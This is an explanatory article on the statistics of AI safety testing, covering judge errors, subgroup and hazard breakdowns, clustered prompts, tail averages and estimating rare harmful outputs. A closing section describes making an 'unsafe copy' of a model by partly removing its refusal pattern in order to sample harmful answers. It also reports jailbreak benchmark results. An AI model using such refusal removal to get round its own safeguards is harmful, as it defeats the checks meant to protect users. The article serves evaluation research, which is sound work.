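In the test from the first section, 950 responses score 1 and 50 score 80. Suppose some of the 50 should have scored 1 but the judge made a mistake, and all the other scores are right.

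| Real failures among the 50 | True mean | Reported mean | 10%-trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 27 | 3.13 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 50 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 1 |

The trimmed mean is 1 however many of the extreme scores are real, because trimming depends only on the order of the scores, and a false 80 ranks the same as a real one. When fewer than 25 of the 50 extreme scores are real, the trimmed mean is closer to the true mean than the reported mean is. A tester who knew that most of the extreme scores were false could therefore get a more accurate figure by trimming. But someone would have to check many of those scores to know that, and the results of that check would give a better estimate than trimming.

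Statistical correction uses evidence about how often the judge is wrong, so it can give a higher rate when more of the flags are real. It corrects the rate for the whole test but can't identify which flagged responses are dangerous, so a developer who wants to fix the failures would still need someone to read the responses. For graded scores, the tester would also need to know how often the judge confuses each level of harm with every other level.

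Re-checking adds new information because a person reads the response, and it takes little time when there are few flags. If three reviewers each checked all 50 extreme responses, they would make 150 judgements, which would take five hours in total at two minutes each. The 27,045 flags in the early MLCommons benchmark would have needed about 81,000 judgements, or 2,700 hours. With that many flags, it makes more sense to check a random sample. Checking 600 would give the share of flags that are correct to within about 4 percentage points.

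Checking only the flagged responses can make the measured violation rate less accurate. It removes false flags but never finds missed violations, so the rate can only fall. In the MLCommons example, re-checking every flag would have cut the rate from 4.8% to about 2.6%, while the audit suggested a true rate of about 15%. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors usually run confirmatory tests only on people who have tested positive.

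Testers can avoid this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged responses, but the sample must be large when misses are rare. If one unflagged response in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers must read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled no unflagged responses for this reason, so its audit can't measure how many failures the judge missed.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Vidgen and colleagues' three annotators all agreed on 85% of responses. Reviewers may also lean towards the judge's verdict if they can see it, as they could in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*. It's better to hide the verdict and mix flagged with unflagged responses.

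A team that can't check everything should usually start with the highest scores. In the example, one false score of 80 raises the mean by 0.079, as much as if the judge had wrongly scored 79 ordinary responses 2 instead of 1.

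## What do results by subgroup reveal, and how can they mislead?

Checking the worst scores can confirm that a model's failures are real, but it doesn't show whether they are concentrated on one kind of prompt. A model with a violation rate of 1.5% might fail at about that rate on everything, or fail often in one subgroup and hardly ever in the others. Results by subgroup distinguish these cases, but they are noisier than the overall rate and depend on which subgroups the tester chose.

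### Hidden strata and worst groups

The best-known example comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The paper measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

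The model was best at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who were already being treated with a chest drain. These patients made up 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, so the average mostly reflected their results. The model did worse on untreated patients, who can die if the diagnosis is missed.

Oakden-Rayner's team called the problem hidden stratification, because the data contained an important subgroup that nobody had labelled. They describe three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can label every subgroup they consider important in advance, someone can read the model's errors and look for a pattern, or a clustering algorithm can group similar cases automatically. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by reading the errors. Clustering also revealed it, since drains appeared in 17% of cases in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few. On a set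 of bone and joint X-rays, though, clustering did not separate the known subgroups well.

Breaking results down by the information already on file can miss these problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical records leave out many image characteristics that make a model perform worse. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the labels developers have. A safety test usually comes with hazard labels, but a weakness linked to the user's apparent age, for example, would stay hidden until someone labelled the prompts by age.

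When the subgroups are known, developers can train a model to do better on the worst one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with a method that minimises the error on whichever group the model does worst on. In one data set, Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

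| Data set | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The new method lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points and raised accuracy in the worst group by 12 to 47 points. It worked only when the researchers also kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly, here by stopping training early.

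A worst-group score is still an average over the cases in that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of cases inside the smallest group, and one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%. Similarly, a model could score well on "violent crime" overall but do poorly on one type of violent crime.

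### AILuminate's lowest-grade rule

MLCommons has used two rules to combine hazard results in its AILuminate benchmark. The trial version, 0.5, covered seven hazards. Vidgen and colleagues graded each model on each hazard, from low to high risk, mostly by comparing its violation rate with that of a reference model. The overall grade was the worst of the seven. They also considered the best grade and the most common grade, but chose the worst to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety.

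Of the 13 models tested, five were high risk overall, four moderate and four moderate-low. Three of the five high-risk models were high risk on every hazard. The other two were lower risk on at least one, but the rule gave them the same overall grade. A developer that fixed six of the seven hazards would also see no change in its model's overall grade.

The benchmark's reference figures show how much the choice of rule matters. Each is the worst result from three candidate models, so the figures may not all come from the same model.

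| Hazard | Prompts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex-related crimes | 2,050 | 3.0% |
| Hate | 27,250 | 1.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2,050 | 0.9% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1,810 | 0.9% |
| Non-violent crimes | 2,530 | 0.7% |
| Violent crimes | 5,110 | 0.5% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 2,290 | 0.3% |

The next table combines these rates in four ways, then repeats the calculation with the rate for sex-related crimes doubled to 6.0%.

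| Rule | Reference figures | With sex-related crimes at 6.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all responses | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Give each hazard equal weight | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Take the median hazard | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Take the worst hazard | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The pooled rate barely moves because sex-related crimes account for less than 5% of the prompts. Hate accounts for 63%, mainly because the designers filled templates with the names of many different groups. Without the hate prompts, the pooled rate would be 0.9%. Pooling gave hate thirteen times the weight of sex-related crimes, although nobody had decided that it should count for that much more.

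The hazard with the highest violation rate doesn't always get the worst grade. A model with a 3.0% rate on sex-related crimes would match the reference and get a moderate grade. A 1.5% rate on weapons would put the same model at five times the reference rate, which is graded high risk. The standard for weapons is stricter only because the reference models rarely failed on those prompts, though many people would want it to be stricter anyway.

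### One weak hazard among twelve

Version 1.0 pools all the responses and publishes a grade for each hazard beside the total. Each of the 12 hazards has 1,000 prompts, so pooling now gives them equal weight. Ghosh and colleagues apply the same cut-offs to the overall result and to each hazard. These include ratios to the reference rate of 0.5 (the limit for "Very Good"), 1.5 (between "Good" and "Fair") and 3 (the limit for "Poor").

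A hypothetical model has a violation rate of 0.5% in each of eleven hazards and 12% in the twelfth. The reference system has a rate of 1.5% in every hazard.

| Rule | Violation rate | Ratio to reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all responses | 1.46% | 0.97 | Good |
| Take the median hazard | 0.5% | 0.33 | Very Good |
| Take the worst hazard | 12% | 8 | Poor |

The model gives 175 unsafe responses out of 12,000, and 120 of them are in the weak hazard. Its overall grade would stay at "Good" until the unsafe rate in that hazard reached 21.5%, and would become "Poor" only at 48.5%. The hazard grades show the problem immediately, because eleven are "Very Good" and one is "Poor".

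The old rule has the opposite weakness. It would give "Poor" both to the first model and to a second model with a rate of 12% in all twelve hazards, even though the second would produce 1,440 unsafe responses, more than eight times as many. A company that can block the first model's weak topic in its own product might reasonably choose that model, but it would need to see the hazard grades to know it had that option.

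Hazard grades can mislead because the benchmark files each unsafe response under the hazard of its prompt, even if the response is harmful in some other way. Ghosh's team gives the example of a response to a defamation prompt that contains no defamation but helps with a non-violent crime. The error band around a result can also span more than one grade, largely because the automated judge makes mistakes.

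Developers also tend to report categories separately, as in the 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. For example, adding together OpenAI's GPT-5.6 forecasts for sexual content and mental health would show violations rising from 0.08% to 0.09% of conversation turns and hide the expected improvement on mental health.

### Averages over models

Results for a group of models can mislead in the same way. In the jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues measured each model's resilience gap, which is its violation rate under attack minus its violation rate on plain prompts. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across eight models.

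That average describes neither the small models nor the large ones. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the average for the five large ones was slightly below zero. Three of the large models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts. The automated judge may also have misread their responses. The researchers can't yet tell which explanation is right. They call the difference between small and large models preliminary because they tested so few models.

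An earlier version of the benchmark reported an average gap of 19.8 points. Maple's team warns against concluding from the two averages that models have become much more resistant to attack, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The small models' gap of 21 points is close to the earlier figure, so much of the apparent progress could come from adding large models to the test.

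The breakdown by hazard also shows that attacks affect hazards differently, which the total hides. Violent crime had the lowest violation rate on plain prompts, 1.56%, but its rate rose to 16.67% under attack, the largest increase of any hazard. The rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Under attack, all eleven hazards had rates between about 15% and 23%, so a hazard that looks safe on plain prompts may be no safer than the others against a determined user.

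*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) found even larger differences between subject areas. The study comes from Aymara, which sells the testing tool used. Contreras scored 20 models in ten domains by their share of safe responses. The mean of the 200 scores was 73.2% and the median was 82.2%. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where the best model scored 45.5%. Part of that gap may reflect the policy being tested, because Contreras counted imitations of public figures as violations, while some developers may regard them as harmless satire.

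Four of the models show how the choice of summary changes the ranking:

| Model | Mean | Median domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 97.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 98.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT 4.1 | 85.5% | 95.5% | 31.8% |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 40.9% |

Grok 3 ranked 13th of the 20 models by mean score but tied for second by worst-domain score. Its worst-domain rank is weak evidence that it has a safer worst case than Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1, because the scores correspond to 9 safe responses out of 22 for Grok 3 and 7 out of 22 for each of the other two.

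Contreras also tested whether the models' means differed. The overall test was just significant (p = 0.04), but no pair of models differed significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons. This analysis treated the large differences between domains as random noise, although every model had answered the same prompts. Comparing models within each domain removes that noise and so makes the overall comparison more precise. Based on the published means and standard deviation, the F statistic, which compares the variation between models with the unexplained variation, would rise from 1.68 to about 6.4.

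### Languages and dialects

A test written only in English can't reveal a weakness in another language. MLCommons publishes AILuminate results for English and French, which leaves out most languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study which found that models are more likely to produce unsafe content, and are worse at following instructions, in languages with little training text.

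The second problem can hide the first, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request may fail to help with it. Ghosh's team saw this in a pilot test of models that read images, with prompts in English and ten other languages. Some openly available models seemed "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the request. Their violation rates could rise as their language skills improved.

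Most of the evidence on dialects is about models' ability, not their safety. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Badhe's review describes similar problems with African American Vernacular English and with Indian languages typed in Roman letters. These findings are a good reason to test dialects separately, but they don't show how much less safe a model is in any of them.

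### Why the worst stratum looks worse than it is

Splitting a test into subgroups leaves fewer prompts in each, so the worst result is partly bad luck. If a model's true violation rate is 2% in each of twelve subgroups of 100 prompts, some subgroups will have no violations and others will have four or five. The highest of the twelve observed rates will average about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate.

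If F(k) is the probability that one stratum has k failures or fewer, and there are K strata, the average number of failures in the worst one is:

expected worst count = [1 − F(0)^K] + [1 − F(1)^K] + [1 − F(2)^K] + …

The bias grows with the number of strata and shrinks with the number of prompts in each. With 100 prompts per stratum, the worst observed rate would average 3.2% for three strata and 5.7% for fifty. With twelve strata of 1,000 prompts each, the size of AILuminate's hazard categories, the worst observed rate would average about 2.75%.

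Even that can affect a grade. If the reference rate were exactly 2%, a model with the same true rate in every hazard would still have about a one in five chance of getting "Fair" or worse in at least one. On a scale where higher is safer, the worst result is the lowest score, which tends to be too low.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in several common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. It is largest when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the bias exactly:

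expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with twelve strata of 100 prompts, the true variance is zero, but the observed rates would have a standard deviation of around 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting the average sampling variance, which is the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, corrects the estimate. An ordinary bootstrap interval often misses the true value because resampling adds more random variation, so Lum's team also corrects for this added variation. On a real income data set, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were after the corrections.

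*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) notes that the bias also affects comparisons between different ways of splitting the data, because its size depends on the number and size of the groups. A model's scores could seem to vary more by language than by hazard simply because the language groups were smaller.

A tester can get an unbiased estimate for the worst stratum by splitting the prompts at random into two halves, using the first to find the worst stratum and the second to measure it. In the example, the second half would give 2% on average. Each estimate uses only half the prompts, though, so writing new prompts for the suspect stratum is better if there is time.

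### Prompts that resemble each other

The calculations so far assume that each prompt gives independent information. Many tests break this assumption by including several versions of the same request. If a model fails on one version, it will probably fail on the others.

Suppose a stratum has 100 prompts, made by writing 20 requests in five versions each, and the model fails on all five versions of two requests. The violation rate is 10%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, but it counts ten separate failures when there are really only two. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the mean within each group of related prompts before squaring them:

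clustered standard error = √[sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²] ÷ n

Here the deviations add up to 4.5 in each of the two failing clusters and −0.5 in each of the other 18. The squares of these 20 totals add up to 45, so the standard error is √45 ÷ 100, or 6.7 percentage points. The margin of error is more than twice as wide as the one the usual formula gives.

For clusters of equal size, a shortcut gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

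design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Vidgen's team built their 43,090 prompts from 725 sentence fragments, or about 59 prompts per fragment. If ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 6.8, and the whole test would be about as informative as 6,300 independent prompts. If the model always treated prompts from the same fragment alike, it would be as informative as 725.

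Clustering also makes the hazard results in the October 2026 benchmark less certain. Eight models answered 24 basic prompts for each hazard, giving 192 responses on plain prompts, so the 1.56% rate for violent crime represents three unsafe responses. Across the eleven hazards, the rates on plain prompts have a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If the 192 responses per hazard were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, so most of the differences would be real. But if the eight models always failed on the same prompts, chance alone could produce about 6.3 points, and the hazards might not differ at all. The truth probably lies between these extremes, depending on how often the models fail on the same prompts.

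Whether the choice of prompts counts as a source of error depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider population need wider margins of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a different result. A clear difference between two models on one benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they differ in general. Someone who reads a hazard grade as a prediction about real requests of that kind needs the wider margin.

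### Partial pooling

A tester with small strata could trust each stratum's own rate, which is noisy, or use the overall rate for all of them, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It moves each stratum's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the stratum has less data:

adjusted rate = w × stratum's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

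where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across strata and σ is the standard error of the stratum's own rate. If the overall rate is 2% and τ is 1 percentage point, a stratum with 6 failures in 100 prompts has a w of about 0.34 and an adjusted rate of 3.4%. With 60 failures in 1,000 prompts, w is 0.84 and the adjusted rate is 5.3%. These figures calculate σ from the overall rate of 2%.

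A hierarchical model, also called a mixed-effects model, estimates τ from the data and makes all the adjustments at once. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* calls these models the standard technique for grouped data and describes their use in defence testing, where results from the same day tend to be alike. For yes/no safety verdicts, a simple version is:

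log-odds of an unsafe response = overall level + stratum effect + prompt effect

The prompt effect accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, so the same statistical model can handle both repeated runs of a prompt and differences between strata. Keller's team applied statistical models of this kind to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower margins of error. The approach also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they were much more consistent on one than the other when they answered the same question repeatedly. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, which the evaluator has to check.

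The standard assumption that stratum effects follow a bell curve can cause trouble in a safety test, because partial pooling then treats a stratum far from the rest as partly a fluke. In the earlier example with eleven hazards at 0.5% and one at 12%, the simple formula would lower the 12% to about 11%, because 1,000 prompts are strong evidence. If the 12% came from only 100 prompts, the formula would lower it to about 7%, a serious understatement if the model really did fail 12% of the time. A tester who uses partial pooling should also publish the raw counts, and add prompts to any stratum where the raw and pooled rates disagree.

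### Who chooses the strata?

Testers can hide a weak stratum by changing its boundaries. Merging the hazard at 12% with three of the hazards at 0.5% would give a combined rate of 3.4%, which would change the rating from "Poor" to "Fair". Merging all twelve hazards gives the overall rating of "Good". Grouping prompts by an unrelated feature would also hide the problem, because each stratum would contain a similar share of the prompts the model handles badly.

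Someone who wants a model to look bad can keep splitting the results until a tiny subgroup has an alarming failure rate. Even without that intention, a tester who compares twelve subgroups with the average at the usual 5% significance threshold has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm when there are no real differences. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.4% for each, but this makes real weaknesses harder to detect in small subgroups.

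There are often several reasonable ways to split a test. Vidgen's team labelled prompts by type of user as well as by hazard, and found that many models gave more unsafe responses to malicious or vulnerable users than to typical ones. Hazard grades alone would not have shown this difference. But only 2.5% of the prompts came from vulnerable users, and all of those were about suicide and self-harm, so readers can infer little from them about how models treat vulnerable users in general.

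Testers can best avoid picking convenient strata by choosing them before seeing the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a NIST draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests. The practices start with defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks, before anyone runs the test or analyses the results. Testers can set the main strata, and the minimum number of prompts in each, at that first stage.

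Evaluators who choose subgroups in advance should still look for others. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains was reviewing errors after the test, and no list of planned subgroups had included them. A pattern found this way still needs checking on new cases. For example, if a safety team notices that many of its model's failures involve one dialect, it can write 200 new prompts in that dialect and 200 matching prompts in the standard language, then compare the violation rates.

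## How can the worst cases be measured when they are rare?

Results by subgroup can miss a model's worst responses if those responses share no feature that the testers have labelled. The tail average, which is the mean of a fixed share of the scores, such as the worst 5%, can be calculated without labels. However, it requires enough bad responses to average, and many models now fail so rarely that a test may not produce any.

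### From a percentile to a tail average

The tail average comes from finance, where firms worry about rare, large losses. In the 1990s their main measure was value at risk (VaR), a percentile of losses. A portfolio's 95% VaR is the smallest amount that its loss has a 95% chance of not exceeding.

A percentile marks where the worst cases start but doesn't depend on how bad they get. In the example with 950 scores of 1 and 50 scores of 80, the 95th percentile is 1. It would still be 1 if the 50 extreme responses scored 100, while the average of the worst 5% would rise from 80 to 100. A 51st response scoring 80 would raise the 95th percentile from 1 to 80 but leave the average of the worst 5% at 80.

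Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any good measure of risk should have. One is that the risk of two combined portfolios should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk (VaR) can break this rule. If two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing $100, each has a 95% VaR of $0, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. Together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is $100. Heath, who co-wrote the paper, warned in a talk of the same title that VaR can discourage diversification.

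The tail average (CVaR) follows the rule. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of a 4% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, so the average loss is $80. For the two loans together, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is about $103, well below $160, the sum of the two separate averages.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate the tail average without first finding the percentile. For n scores and a worst share *a*, their formula is:

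F(t) = t + [max(0, s₁ − t) + … + max(0, sₙ − t)] ÷ (a × n)

tail average = the lowest value of F(t) for any t

Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second term by the number of scores above t divided by a × n. These changes cancel out when exactly a × n scores lie above t, so t is then the point where the worst share begins.

With 1,000 scores and a worst share of 5%, a × n is 50. In the example, F(0) is 4,950 ÷ 50 = 99, F(1) is 1 + (50 × 79) ÷ 50 = 80, and F(90) is 90. The lowest value of F is 80. For the worst 10%, a × n is 100, and the lowest value is F(1) = 1 + 3,950 ÷ 100 = 40.5. Standard software can minimise F easily, so an investor can search for the portfolio with the lowest tail average. A developer could search for the model settings with the lowest tail average in the same way.

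Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper assumes that losses vary continuously, with no ties. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, explain that in general the tail average is a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. For the worst 10% in the example, half the weight goes to the 90th percentile, which is 1, and half to the scores beyond it, all 80, which again gives 40.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev's follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers the kinds of distribution that come from finite samples, such as test scores.

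### How the cut-off changes the result

No rule fixes the share of scores to average. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 10%, 5% and 1% as common choices in finance. The table applies these and other shares to the example:

| Worst share | Prompts averaged | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 80 |
| 10% | 100 | 40.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 20.75 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 4.95 (the mean) |

The tail average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the testers added 1,000 more ordinary prompts, each scoring 1, the worst 5% would be 100 prompts instead of 50. The tail average would fall from 80 to 40.5, even though the model had failed on the same prompts. A tester can therefore make a tail average look better by padding the test with easy prompts, just as with a mean.

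A tail average can also hide a catastrophe among milder failures. Suppose two models each give 1,000 responses. The first model's 50 worst responses include 5 that score 100 and 45 that score 10, while the second model's 50 worst all score 20. The worst-5% averages are 19 and 20, so the first model looks slightly safer. The worst-0.5% averages are 100 and 20, which reveals the first model's severe failures. But each of these averages uses only five responses, so a single judging error could change either one a lot.

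### Means and tail averages for eleven models

Abhishek and colleagues designed SHARP to show that means hide the worst behaviour. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models. Three AI judges, which did not know which model had written each response, rated it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The researchers combined the judges' ratings into a harm level h between 0 and 1 for each of the four kinds of harm, and then added them up on a logarithmic scale:

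log-risk = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A harm level of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the log-risk, and a level of 0.99 adds 4.6. The scale therefore heavily weights harm levels close to the maximum. This choice about severity affects the mean as well as the tail average. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Model | Mean log-risk | Worst-5% average | 95% interval for the worst-5% average |
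|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
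| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Ranking the eleven models by mean gives almost the same order as ranking them by tail average. The only two that change places are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a slightly better mean, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a better tail average.

The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can have tail risks that differ more than twofold. When two models' tail averages differ by a factor of two or more, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Across the whole table, the highest mean is almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is only about 5 times the lowest. The tail averages are further apart in absolute terms, but that is partly because they are larger.

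The two measures agree partly because the mean already includes the worst responses. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. They also agree because the models that did badly on their worst prompts generally did badly on the others too.

Even the one change of order may be due to chance, because each tail average is based on about 45 prompts. The intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overlap, but the models could still differ. Abhishek's team calculated intervals for the differences between models and found that 44 of the 55 pairs were clearly separated, but the paper doesn't print the interval for this pair. If the two models' sampling errors were independent, the difference of 0.28 would have a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.87. The errors could be related because both models answered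 the same prompts. However, the printed interval for the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro is about as wide as independent errors would make it, so the data probably don't establish the true order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their means are also too close to separate.

The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and the tail average, so both measures favour the same model. An appendix nevertheless presents the pair as a "decision flip", a concrete case in which the two measures lead to different choices. The difference between their tail averages is 0.45, with an interval from −0.23 to 1.25.

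The tail ranking is fairly stable. Averaging the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% instead of the worst 5% reversed only one of the 55 pairs of models in each case. Removing Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel of judges reversed three. Both judges were also among the eleven models tested, and the researchers had no human ratings to check the judges against.

SHARP therefore gives little evidence that mean scores mislead people comparing real models, although constructed examples prove that they can. The tail average is still useful for deciding whether one model's worst responses are tolerable. Abhishek's team suggest setting a limit on the tail average and excluding any model above it, which doesn't require a reliable ranking of close competitors.

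### When a test finds no failures

A tail average can't describe failures that never occurred during the test. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 0.3% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. A tester who finds no failures in 1,000 prompts can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For n prompts with no failures, this upper limit is close to 3 ÷ n.

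| Prompts with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The upper limit on the true failure rate is higher if the judge misses failures. If the judge catches 80% of them, 1,000 results with no detected failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.37%. The limit is also higher if many of the prompts are versions of the same request.

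Even a million prompts may be too few to find the worst cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion real uses would include about a hundred.

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful response, instead of recording whether one response was harmful. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses once may get a harmful response on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they took the model's most predictable answer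 and then drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these answers may have been wrongly judged harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Phi-4 and Olmo, because their figures are much lower, but false flags could explain part of the increase in the other models.

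### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester samples from a source that produces the event more often, then adjusts the estimate to account for this.

They first make an unsafe copy of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that goes with refusing, and partly remove it. The copy then answers the harmful prompt many times, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or safe. Finally, the researchers weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy:

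estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × original model's probability of the answer ÷ copy's probability of the answer]

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives it half the time. Each time the answer appears, its weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 attempts the copy produces it about 250 times, so the average weight per attempt is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, the correct probability. With 500 attempts on the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

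The copy has to stay fairly close to the original. If the researchers remove too much of the refusal pattern, the copy writes answers that the original would almost never write, and a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell's team therefore blend the copy's word choices with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

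The method's estimates generally matched those from direct sampling, but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, two problems that arise with harmless questions.

The comparison with direct sampling covered only requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it doesn't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The estimate can also be too low if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe copy rarely does. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside testers can't use it on closed ones.

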